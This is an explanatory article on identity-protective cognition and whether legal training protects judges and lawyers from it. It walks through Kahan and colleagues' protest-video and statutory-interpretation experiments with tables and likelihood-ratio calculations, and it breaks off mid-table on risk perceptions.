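# Do professional judges and other experts resist identity-protective cognition?

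## What identity-protective cognition is and how it is tested

Identity-protective cognition is people's tendency to interpret evidence, arguments and rules in ways that protect their standing in a group that matters to them, such as a political party, a church or a circle of like-minded friends. Psychologists and legal scholars use the idea to explain why Americans with different politics disagree about factual questions, such as whether humans are warming the climate, whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate, and whether deep burial makes nuclear waste safe.

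Most of the evidence on identity-protective cognition comes from members of the public. Much less of it concerns people whose work is to weigh evidence impartially, such as judges, lawyers, physicians, scientists and, in some proposals for supervising AI, the experts who would decide which of two AI debaters argued better. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) cites polls in which about three-quarters of Americans say that judges' personal political views shape their rulings. This belief is weak evidence that judges are biased, because people who protect their group's standing will see bias even in correct rulings that go against the group.

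### Motivated reasoning, and the kind that protects a group

Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning, which means fitting one's assessment of information to a goal other than accuracy, such as money, comfort or a good opinion of oneself. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, give the example of a coffee drinker who hears that a new study has found coffee to be unhealthy. The news threatens a daily pleasure, so the drinker looks for flaws in the study. This motive need not involve a group. A resident of a town that depends on growing coffee might drink only tea, and so have no such pleasure to defend. If she still looks for flaws in the study because agreeing with it would set her against her neighbors, her reasoning is identity-protective.

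Real cases are rarely so clear-cut. The coffee drinker may also be defending an identity as someone whose day is built around coffee. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest a continuum in which the more central a belief is to a person's identity, the more bias we should expect when something challenges it.

Identity-protective cognition does not require dishonesty. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group based at Yale, treats a 1950s study by Hastorf and Cantril as the first demonstration of motivated reasoning. The study showed students from two Ivy League colleges a film of a football game between their schools. The students tended to accept the referee's disputed calls when the calls helped their own side. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor behind much of the later research, stresses that the students did not treat loyalty as a reason for what they saw and that, as far as they knew,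 they were just watching the game. He says people can reach the same result by seeking out evidence that suits their group, scrutinizing that evidence less, or putting more trust in sources from their own side.

Kahan's *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013) uses incentives to explain why a question about nuclear waste can become a test of loyalty. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, because one vote and one household's purchases are too small to matter. But the same opinion can harm her considerably if the people she depends on take it as a sign that she is stupid or untrustworthy, so the biased belief may serve her better. The incentives are different for a court judge or a surgeon, whose mistakes affect other people, though that alone does not remove the pressure to agree with their group.

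### Measuring where a person's loyalties lie

To test for this bias, researchers must know beforehand which answer each person's group would welcome. They can predict this from party affiliation, but Kahan and his co-workers mostly use cultural worldview, a person's position on two scales they adapted from Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's work on how societies select the dangers they worry about.

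One scale runs from hierarchy, the view that authority should follow settled social roles, to egalitarianism, which holds that such roles are a bad basis for distributing power and wealth. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should secure their own well-being without collective help or interference, to communitarianism, which treats that well-being as a shared responsibility. Respondents rate statements on six points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts toward hierarchy, and agreeing that the government should stop telling people how to live counts toward individualism. The usual short questionnaire has twelve statements. For their study of court judges, Kahan and colleagues cut it to four, two per scale, because they expected judges to be reluctant to answer many questions about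 their values.

Crossing the two scales gives four groups. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers, since accepting them would justify restrictions on the commerce and industry they value. Egalitarian communitarians see industry as a source of inequality and readily believe that it does harm. The other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, disagree over abortion and gay rights.

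These positions correlate only modestly with the left–right scale, and Kahan and colleagues think they capture differences that the scale misses. They present them as one candidate measure among several. Any broad measure will be wrong about some people. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that some conservatives strongly favor climate policy and some liberals oppose it, so a worldview score predicts their reactions incorrectly. Such errors will usually make a real effect look smaller rather than produce a false one.

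### Why disagreement is not yet bias

Polarization, in this literature, is a difference in answers that tracks worldview or party. It is tempting to go straight from polarization to bias, above all when two camps read the same evidence and end up further apart. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, uses a small piece of arithmetic to show why the step fails. It starts from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

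posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence, and the posterior odds express how probable they think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem does not specify how to determine that weight. Someone who wants the truth bases it on the quality of the evidence, while someone engaged in identity-protective cognition bases it, without noticing, on how agreeing with the claim would affect their standing in their group.

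Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study supporting the claim that humans are the main cause of climate change. All six give the study the same weight, a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 (a probability of 33%) and ends at 1.5 to 1 (60%), so she changes sides. The other two Democrats, who also had not seen the study before, move from 67% to 86% and from 91% to 97%. Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01 to 1 and ends at 0.03 to 1. Her odds have also tripled, but she still thinks the claim is almost certainly false. The other two Republicans, Ron and Rose, had already seen the study. Their prior odds include it, so they correctly leave those odds unchanged.

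On average, the Democrats have gone from about 64% to 81%, while the Republicans have stayed at about 26%. The gap has grown from 38 points to 55, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Physicians or judges who split along party lines could also have reasoned well but read different things over the years.

Identity-protective cognition is hard to distinguish from confirmation bias, which means judging new evidence by its fit with what one already believes, whatever one's group would like. Partisans mostly believe what they want to be true, so an observer who sees them reject a study cannot tell whether a prior belief or a wish was the cause. Kahan addresses this by leaving the beliefs alone and changing what the evidence would mean for the group. In one experiment he describes, people with pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming much stronger after reading about geoengineering,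 a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter emission limits. Confirmation bias alone would not predict either shift, but it does seem to have its own effect. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who measured people's beliefs and wishes separately and found that both skewed ratings of a fictitious study.

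### Changing a detail that should not matter

The design that researchers now prefer shares its main idea with the geoengineering experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of two versions of a problem. Both versions have the same evidence and the same rule for deciding the problem, but they differ in one detail that does not affect the right answer and reverses which group would welcome it. The researchers then check whether opposed groups move in opposite directions when the detail changes.

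A gap between the groups does not by itself show identity-protective cognition, for the reasons Daphne and Rita illustrate. A shift between versions is more informative, because random assignment gives both versions readers with the same mix of prior beliefs and prior reading. Differences in beliefs or reading therefore cannot explain why one group judges one version more harshly than the other while the opposing group judges it more leniently.

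Lord, Ross and Lepper came close to this design in 1979. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of studies on deterrence, keeping the methods constant and varying only the results. Each side rated the studies that supported its view as stronger. Kahan cautions that the same people read both kinds of study just after stating their views, and may have felt obliged to defend those views. In later experiments, each person sees only one version.

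The test therefore depends on the detail being irrelevant, which is hard to guarantee in law because many legal rules cannot be applied without a value judgment. The Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in "restraint of trade", and a court needs some idea of what competition is for before it can decide which agreements those are. Justice William O. Douglas took the populist view that the law should keep economic power dispersed, while Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, held that it should serve the welfare of consumers. Each man's reading suited his politics, but Kahan and colleagues regard both as ordinary legal reasoning because the statute leaves the courts to decide the purpose of competition.

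Values of this kind are intrinsic to law because a judge needs them to apply the rule. Extrinsic values have no legal bearing. If Douglas or Bork had decided an antitrust case by the religion of the parties, or by whether the outcome would help a presidential candidate, no lawyer would have defended the decision. An experimenter who gave judges a "restraint of trade" problem might well find a political split, but would learn little from it because the split could reflect intrinsic values. The detail that the experimenter changes between versions of a problem therefore has to be extrinsic.

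One objection is that this distinction relies on the legal profession's own sense of what counts as a valid argument. A test confined to extrinsic details can show whether a decision maker favors a group contrary to the rule, but not whether the profession allows too much politics into the rule itself. It will therefore do little to reassure someone who thinks politics enters the law mainly through choices like the one between Douglas and Bork.

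Free speech law suits the design unusually well because the First Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government punish protesters for blocking a door but not for their message, so their cause is extrinsic to the case. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) asked about 200 American adults to play jurors in a lawsuit against police officers who had broken up a demonstration. The police said that the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the protesters said that they had only expressed their views. The jurors watched a video and reported what it showed.

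Half of the viewers believed they were watching opponents of abortion outside an abortion clinic. The rest believed the same people were outside a military recruitment center, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then kept openly gay people out of the armed forces. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the team could find no stock footage that would pass for both, so it cut the video from 90 minutes of film of a street protest against the anti-gay Westboro church in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A pretest on judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

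The shares of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians were as follows:

| Worldview | Told "abortion clinic" | Told "recruitment center" |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists nearly swapped positions when the protesters' cause changed. Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking when the cause was gay rights, and both egalitarian groups saw more when it was opposition to abortion. About 200 people were divided among eight cells, so no single percentage is very reliable, but the shifts are consistent in direction and range from 21 to 35 percentage points.

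Prior beliefs remain a rival explanation for the result. A viewer who already believed that anti-abortion protesters tend to obstruct doorways could have interpreted ambiguous footage accordingly, without any motive to protect a group. That viewer would still be letting the protesters' cause decide whether they had broken the law, which the First Amendment is meant to prevent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the protesters' cause changed the jurors' findings of fact than it is evidence of the jurors' motives.

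Replications with lay people have had mixed results. A preregistered study of 504 people in Britain, listed in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control* (2025), found motivated reasoning on several political and non-political topics. The well-known claim that people who are good with numbers show more of it has held up less well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) found no such link in a large American sample.

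The jurors in the protest experiment had no legal training, whereas judges have spent years learning to set aside who the parties are and what they stand for. Does professional training affect identity-protective cognition?

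## Why professional training might protect, and why it might not

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, as when someone recognizes a friend's face, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, as when someone fills in a tax form. One of the two main theories about professionals such as lawyers and physicians attributes their protection from identity-protective cognition largely to a well-trained System 1. The other holds that a strong System 2 makes the bias worse. Neither theory attributes protection to years of practice in careful thought, even though many errors of judgment come from trusting quick impressions that careful thought would have corrected.

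### Recognizing what kind of case it is

The first theory starts from the work of Howard Margolis, who argued in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987) that even rule-following comes down to recognizing patterns. People match what is in front of them to a stored prototype, or typical example, usually before they start to reason consciously. Everyone does this with faces, and experts also do it with material that means little to other people. Kahan and colleagues, who build on Margolis, give the example of strong chess players, whose advantage comes less from calculating further ahead than from seeing that a position resembles others that have turned out well.

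In this account, recognition and analysis depend on each other. A physician needs System 2 to interpret test results, but first chooses which tests to order by matching the patient's symptoms to remembered diseases. A physician who never thinks of the right disease will probably never collect the evidence for it. Analysis in turn improves recognition, because reviewing successes and failures changes what physicians notice in later patients and makes their first impressions more reliable over years of practice.

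Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, had already described something similar in lawyers. He thought that formal rules rarely settle a difficult case by logic alone, yet he observed that lawyers can predict the outcome of legal disputes "to a truly amazing degree". He attributed this to situation sense, a perception that lawyers acquire through training and experience. It lets them recognize a dispute as a familiar type and see the proper result for that type. He still saw a real purpose in legal argument, because a good argument gets other lawyers to see the case as the writer does.

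Kahan and colleagues suggest that situation sense could protect against identity-protective cognition by directing attention. In the lawsuit over the broken-up protest, a lay juror may mainly notice that the protesters oppose abortion. A lawyer who knows many free speech cases would look instead at whether anyone blocked the door, because that kind of fact decided the earlier cases. The lawyer would pay little attention to the protesters' cause, so it would have little chance to affect the lawyer's conclusion, even without a special effort to be fair.

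The theory allows that two lawyers may disagree about a close case while each accepts that the other has relied on considerations the law permits, but it implies that their disagreements will not follow their worldviews. It also implies that training protects lawyers only on questions for which they have prototypes, since remembering many court cases does not help them decide whether nuclear waste is safe. Kahan and colleagues quote a similar point from research on managers, whose trained intuitions may serve them well at the office but mislead them at home.

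The evidence from chess and medical diagnosis shows that recognition can make experts accurate, but not that it keeps them neutral. Nobody's political group has a preferred answer in those tasks, so they don't test whether political loyalty affects which prototype comes to mind. Suppose protesters stand so close to a clinic door that patients have to squeeze past. The scene resembles both a lawful picket and an unlawful blockade, and a judge who dislikes the protesters may simply see a blockade.

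Agreement among judges may also have causes other than perception. Llewellyn listed fourteen factors that steady the work of appellate courts, including written opinions, group decisions and a factual record closed before the appeal begins. A judge who answers a researcher's questionnaire alone has none of these supports, so the questionnaire is a fairer test of situation sense than a courtroom would be.

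### Better tools for defending one's side

The opposing theory follows from Kahan's argument that a biased belief can serve a citizen better than an accurate one. If so, people who reason well should be especially good at forming such beliefs. Kahan points out that people who avoid effortful thinking can usually stay in line with their group by copying their peers and following its leaders. People with strong analytical skills can also find flaws in unwelcome evidence and work out which answer to an unfamiliar technical question suits their side. They are more likely to notice when evidence threatens the group, so they should feel pressure to resist it more often.

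This argument applies especially to lawyers. Psychologists often compare motivated reasoning to a lawyer building a case for a client, which is something lawyers practice. They learn to argue either side of a question and to explain away an awkward precedent, so they have more ways than a layperson to read an ambiguous statute as they prefer.

Court judges also do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Kahan and colleagues cite a sample of 250 state court judges who averaged 1.23 correct answers, compared with about 0.65 for the public. A member of the public with the judges' average score would rank between the 75th and 90th percentiles. If reflection strengthens identity-protective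 cognition, court judges should be more prone to it than most of the public.

The evidence for this theory came mainly from two experiments. In Kahan's study of 1,750 American adults, those who scored highest on the reflection test were the most likely to show politically motivated reasoning. In a later experiment, Kahan and his colleagues gave people a table of results from a study and asked what it showed. People who were good with numbers did better when the study was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they did better only if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate partisans disagreed most about the gun-control results.

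Later research has mostly failed to find this pattern. When Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the table experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political issues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped them by the same amount whether it did or not. In a preregistered British study reported in *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) found at most a small link between reflection and motivated reasoning, and on political topics reflective people were probably slightly less biased. But in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation*, which includes experiments in the United States and Greece, more reflective people showed more political bias, though only when they judged news about policy.

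These results weaken the case that professionals are more biased than other people, but they do not show that training helps. In three studies with 2,799 participants, McKenna and Dunning (2024), *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, found that statistical training did not reduce the bias. Participants reached correct conclusions more often when they liked those conclusions, but often for invalid reasons. General reasoning skill thus seems neither to cause nor to cure the bias. If professionals do resist it, the reason is probably something more specific to their work.

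Besides situation sense, another possible explanation is that professional problems are easier for professionals. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British participants a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Like the participants who saw the percentages, an expert reading evidence in her own field may be able to see what it shows without much effort, and so have less need to rely on what her side believes. Both explanations predict that experts are protected only within their field, so finding that limit would not help us choose between them.

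### Four hypotheses

Kahan and colleagues turned this dispute into four hypotheses about legal professionals:

- **Universal vulnerability:** professionals are as exposed as everyone else, inside their field and outside it.
- **General immunity:** legal training protects reasoning on every subject.
- **Domain-specific immunity:** legal training and experience protect lawyers and court judges, but only when they reason about law.
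- **Acquired neutrality:** the protection comes from the habit of judging, so court judges have it and lawyers do not. In a broad version the habit protects court judges on every subject, and in a narrow version it protects them only when they decide legal questions.

The table shows whom each hypothesis expects to show identity-protective cognition.

| Hypothesis | Public | Law students | Lawyers | Court judges |
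|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal vulnerability | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks |
| General immunity | Legal and non-legal tasks | Both, but less than the public | Neither | Neither |
| Domain-specific immunity | Legal and non-legal tasks | Non-legal tasks; legal tasks less than the public | Non-legal tasks only | Non-legal tasks only |
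| Acquired neutrality (broad) | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Neither |
| Acquired neutrality (narrow) | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Legal and non-legal tasks | Non-legal tasks only |

Kahan and colleagues would have found general immunity shocking, because legal training consists largely of critical reasoning, which they believed made the bias worse. The later replications make immunity somewhat less surprising, though McKenna and Dunning's result still counts against it. The amplification theory implies that professionals are more biased than the public, but the table has no row for that possibility. Kahan and colleagues treated the theory as support for universal vulnerability, but the two would look different in the data.

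Lawyers and law students make the comparison informative. If lawyers resist the bias on legal tasks, the habit of judging cannot be the whole explanation. But lawyers might resist it because of the sort of person who goes into law, rather than because of anything they learn there. Law students help test this because they have already chosen law and been admitted to law school, but have little experience. If they are more biased than practicing lawyers, selection into law school cannot fully account for the lawyers' resistance.

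### Which professions could acquire this protection

If the protection comes from prototypes, members of a profession must see many similar cases, find out when they were wrong, and learn from a shared set of examples to have it. Research on expert intuition supports the first two conditions. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that skill in decision making is real but develops only under certain conditions.

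In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported several years of joint work on when expert intuition can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that an intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions, and some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. In long-term political forecasting, where experts don't meet both conditions, a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

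Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that placed court judges among the professions that performed poorly, alongside stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. The review concerned expert judgment in general rather than political bias, so it does not refute situation sense, but it does cast doubt on whether court judges get the feedback they would need. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may learn that he has fled, but one who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what he would have done if released. Feedback on how a judge reads a statute comes from other lawyers, through appeals and criticism, and many rulings never receive any.

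Feedback from other lawyers teaches judges to agree with their profession, since no outside fact settles what an ambiguous statute means. This may be enough to discourage partisan readings if the profession is politically mixed. But if most lawyers lean the same way, new ones could absorb that leaning as they learn the job, and their agreement would look like neutrality. Kahneman and Klein give an extreme example of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

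Physicians appear on both Shanteau's list of good performers and his list of poor ones. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. A physician may recognize a common illness at once and have no special skill with a rare one. Policy staff are probably in a worse position to learn from experience, because the effects of a law take years to appear and are hard to separate from those of other events. They also come from many kinds of training, so they may share few prototypes. Shanteau counted astronomers and physicists as good performers, but a scientist who estimates risks decades ahead has to wait much longer than they do to learn whether the estimate was right.

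Professionals cannot tell by introspection whether their training protects them. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot tell from the experience of an intuition whether it comes from skill, and that experts can feel sure of themselves on tasks where they have none. Richard Posner, a federal judge, wrote that judges do draw on their cultural outlook when they assess empirical claims. Kahan and colleagues give this admission no weight as evidence, because people cannot reliably detect unconscious bias in themselves or, by casual observation, in the people they work with. Kahan and colleagues therefore gave judges the same kind of test that researchers had given to the public.

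## The experiment that compared judges, lawyers, law students and the public

Kahan and colleagues gave two short legal problems to 1,554 people and asked them to rule as a judge would. The participants then rated dangers to society, such as global warming and the legalization of marijuana. The four questions about cultural worldview came last, because answering them earlier might have put people in a partisan frame of mind.

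The polling firm YouGov supplied 800 members of the public, a sample built to resemble the adult population of the United States. The 253 judges sat on state courts, about half trial and half appellate. About 200 of them had responded to invitations sent to people attending judicial conferences, and the rest came from the audience of two online lectures. The lawyers came from six states and Washington, D.C. The students attended Harvard, Yale, Temple or William & Mary and had finished at least one semester of law school. The article reports 217 lawyers and 284 students in its abstract, but 225 and 250 in its body. Only the abstract's figures add up to 1,554, and the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

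Lawyers and judges were on average somewhat more communitarian than the public, and lawyers and students were more egalitarian. But these differences were minor. Group membership explained less than a tenth of the variation on either worldview scale, so each profession included people with opposed worldviews whose rulings could be compared.

### Water in the desert and a leaked police file

In the problem called Littering, the federal government wants to fine people who left 400 ten-gallon water dispensers in a desert wildlife refuge on the Mexican border. At $500 per dispenser, the fines could reach $200,000. The law forbids "littering, disposing, or depositing any form of garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in the refuge. The defendants argue that they meant to reuse the dispensers and so had not thrown anything away. The government answers that they "deposited" the dispensers by leaving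 them unattended, and that "junk" and "debris" cover any man-made object foreign to the habitat.

Half the participants read that the defendants belonged to an immigrant-aid group and had left the water for migrants at risk of dying of thirst while crossing the border. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who planned to drink the water while building a border fence. Kahan and colleagues expected hierarchical individualists to be harsher on the aid group and egalitarian communitarians to be harsher on the fence builders.

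The other problem, Disclosure, concerns a police officer whose sister runs a family-planning center. He learns from a confidential police file that a job applicant at the center belongs to a group opposed to its work, and he tells his sister. A state law makes it a felony to "knowingly" violate its ban on disclosing such information. The officer admits that he knew the file was confidential but says he had never heard of the law. Participants had to decide whether the prosecution must prove that he knew he was breaking the law.

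In one version, the center provides information about abortion and the applicant belongs to an anti-abortion group. In the other, a religious center counsels women on alternatives to abortion and the applicant belongs to an abortion-rights group. The researchers predicted that hierarchical communitarians would be more lenient toward the officer who protected the religious center, and egalitarian individualists toward the officer who protected the abortion information center.

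Both laws can be read in more than one way. The US Supreme Court has interpreted "knowingly" both ways. It held in 1971 that a defendant need not know that a regulation exists, and in 1985 that prosecutors had to prove a man knew he had acquired food stamps illegally.

The test also requires that the detail changed between versions be legally irrelevant. Kahan and colleagues vouch for this as "a group of lawyers and one judge". Their claim is easy to accept for Disclosure but less so for Littering. The fence builders would be returning to their own water for three months, while the aid group had left its dispensers for strangers, which looks a little more like abandoning the dispensers. On the other hand, a judge might hesitate to read a littering law in a way that punishes people for preventing deaths. These differences could make one version look worse than the other, but they should affect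 people of every worldview in roughly the same way, so they largely cancel out when the researchers compare opposed groups.

### How each group ruled

The percentages of participants who found a violation in Littering were as follows:

| Group | Worldview | Immigrant-aid group | Fence builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% |
| Public | Egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% |
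| Law students | Hierarchical individualist | 63% | 36% |
| Law students | Egalitarian communitarian | 43% | 32% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical individualist | 40% | 33% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian communitarian | 33% | 25% |

The corresponding figures for Disclosure were:

| Group | Worldview | Center offering abortion information | Religious center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchical communitarian | 53% | 39% |
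| Public | Egalitarian individualist | 52% | 60% |
| Law students | Hierarchical communitarian | 78% | 63% |
| Law students | Egalitarian individualist | 65% | 86% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical communitarian | 83% | 82% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian individualist | 88% | 95% |

The judges ruled much as the lawyers did. Clear majorities found no violation in Littering and a violation in Disclosure, whichever version they read. In Littering, judges of both worldviews were slightly harsher on the aid group than on the fence builders.

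The identity effect is the change in the probability of a ruling when that ruling affirms rather than threatens the decider's group. We can estimate it roughly from the tables. In Littering, hierarchical individualists among the public were 36 points more likely to find a violation by the aid group than by the fence builders, while egalitarian communitarians were 22 points more likely to find one by the fence builders. Both shifts favored the participants' own side, so the average effect is 29 points. Among lawyers, hierarchical individualists shifted 7 points toward their own side and egalitarian communitarians shifted 8 points away from theirs, so the average is close to zero.

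For their published estimates, Kahan and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that takes account of each person's exact worldview scores instead of sorting people into four boxes. It gave these identity effects, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error:

| Group | Littering | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
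| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Court judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The minus signs mean that judges leaned slightly against their own side, by an amount that chance could easily produce. The judges' average effect was 27 points below the public's (±14), and the lawyers' was 20 points below (±16). Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. On these two problems, legal professionals were less biased than the public, which is strong evidence against universal vulnerability.

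The experiment is much less informative about differences among the professionals. Judges and lawyers differed by 8 points, with a margin of error of 19, so the results are very weak evidence about whether the habit of judging adds anything to legal training. Kahan and colleagues calculate that the data fit a 10-point advantage for judges only 1.2 times as well as no advantage.

The students' results are also hard to interpret. Their average effect of 12 points is not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the public's 22. Kahan and colleagues favor an effect about half as large as the public's, because it fits the data roughly twice as well as an effect of the same size as the public's. They infer that lawyers' professional judgment begins to form in law school and continues to develop afterward. That is plausible, but the lawyers' effect was only 10 points smaller than the students',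 and the margin of error for that difference is about 20 points when the two published margins are combined. The students also came from just four law schools, including Harvard and Yale, so they may differ from the lawyers in more than experience. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the lawyers' smaller effect comes from what people learn in practice or from the kind of person who goes into law.

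### How much bias the judges' results rule out

A result close to zero can mean that there is no bias or that the study was too small to find it. To separate these possibilities, Kahan and colleagues calculated likelihood ratios for different assumptions about the true effect. The calculation treats the possible results as a bell curve centered on the assumed true effect, and the height of the curve at the observed result is proportional to

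exp[−(observed effect − true effect)² ÷ (2 × standard error²)]

The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study. For judges, the observed effect was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.06. If the true effect is 0, the result is 0.05 away from it, or 0.83 standard errors, and the formula gives 0.71. If the true effect is 0.10, the result is 0.15 away, or 2.5 standard errors, and the formula gives 0.044. Dividing 0.71 by 0.044 gives a likelihood ratio of about 16 in favor of no bias.

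| Assumed true effect | Distance from the result, in standard errors | Height of the curve | Likelihood ratio favoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.044 | 16 |
| 0.22 | 4.50 | 0.00004 | about 18,000 |

Kahan and colleagues report 2.7 where the table has 2.8, and 20 where it has 16. Rounding in the published figures can explain both differences. The researchers see little point in giving an exact number for the last comparison, because the judges' answers are so clearly incompatible with a bias as large as the public's.

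A smaller bias is harder to rule out. Someone who began by thinking that no bias and a 5-point bias were equally likely should now give the 5-point bias about a one in four chance. The 95% margin also allows for a small bias, since −5 plus or minus 12 runs from −17 to +7. A 7-point bias would give litigants good reason to object, because about seven in every hundred rulings in cases like these would change if the parties' politics were reversed.

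The ratios depend a good deal on the judges' observed effect being negative, meaning that they leaned against their own side. If the effect had been exactly zero, with the same standard error, the ratio favoring no bias over a 10-point bias would have been 4 instead of 16, and the ratio favoring no bias over a 5-point bias would have been only 1.4. None of the four hypotheses predicted a negative effect, so the part of the evidence that depends on it is probably luck.

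Kahan and colleagues had planned for about 225 people in each professional group, which they expected would give them a better than 80% chance of detecting a bias half as large as the public's. Based on the standard error they obtained for judges, the chance of detecting an 11-point effect in that group was a little under 50%.

Kahan wrote in a Cultural Cognition Project blog post, *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, that the judges had received a "clean bill of health". That is too strong, because the experiment could have missed a bias of several points. His co-author Danieli Evans was more careful in *Are judges simply 'politicians in robes'?* (2015), describing judges as "far less influenced by their ideology than members of the public", which the results support.

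### When professionals already agree

These problems left few lawyers or judges undecided, which makes bias harder to detect. In the Disclosure problem, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation in every combination of worldview and version. Lawyers learn early that ignorance of the law rarely excuses a crime, and this may have decided the question for most of them. When nearly everyone has a strong reason to rule one way, a modest political preference will change few rulings, even if it affects how everyone thinks.

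One way to check for this is to compare odds instead of percentages. Moving from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a violation by 1.5, while moving from 85% to 95% more than triples them, so odds register changes near the top of the scale that percentages make look small. The coefficients that Kahan and colleagues published allow the calculation. For people one standard deviation from average on both worldview scales, a politically welcome outcome multiplied the odds of finding a violation by these amounts:

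| Group | Littering | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Law students | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Lawyers | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Court judges | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A value of 1 means no effect, and a value below 1 means that people leaned against their own side. The judges' values are below 1 in both problems, so a hidden effect in the predicted direction does not explain their result. The evidence that lawyers resist the bias looks weaker. Their identity effect in Disclosure was less than a third of the public's in percentage points, but the two were much closer when measured in odds. The lawyers' figure is too imprecise to distinguish from either the public's or no effect, so Disclosure is little help in judging whether lawyers resist the bias. Littering is the better test for them because between a quarter and two-fifths of them found a violation, so that share had room to rise or fall.

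Kahan and colleagues would probably object to treating agreement as a flaw. The public split almost evenly on Disclosure, and neither dictionaries nor grammar settled either problem. If lawyers still found the answers fairly clear, their training must have made them so, which is what situation sense is supposed to do. The theory requires only that lawyers not divide by worldview, and those who dissented in Littering did not divide much that way.

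This reply supports the claim that training protects judges by helping them recognize an answer, but it leaves open what happens when training doesn't supply one. Politically important cases often reach the higher courts because good lawyers disagree about them. A more demanding experiment would first find problems that divide judges about evenly and then vary the parties' politics.

The randomized versions also provide some evidence that the lawyers' agreement did not come only from a shared political leaning. Lawyers of both opposed worldviews were slightly harsher on the aid group than on the fence builders, whereas a shared preference for immigrants should have made them more lenient toward the aid group.

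### Views on climate and marijuana

On questions outside the law, the professionals were divided much as other people are, and all four groups polarized on climate change and marijuana. Participants rated eight dangers from "no risk at all" to "very high risk", and Kahan and colleagues combined these ratings into two scales. The environmental scale covered global warming, nuclear power, and air and water pollution. The social-deviance scale covered marijuana legalization, teenage pregnancy, drug trafficking and domestic terrorism.

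The published coefficients imply the following gaps, in standard deviations, between people with opposed worldviews. The environmental column compares egalitarian communitarians with hierarchical individualists, and the social-deviance column compares hierarchical communitarians with egalitarian individualists.

| Group | Environmental dangers | Social deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.40 | 0.26 |
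| Law students | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| Lawyers | 0.66 | 0.30 |
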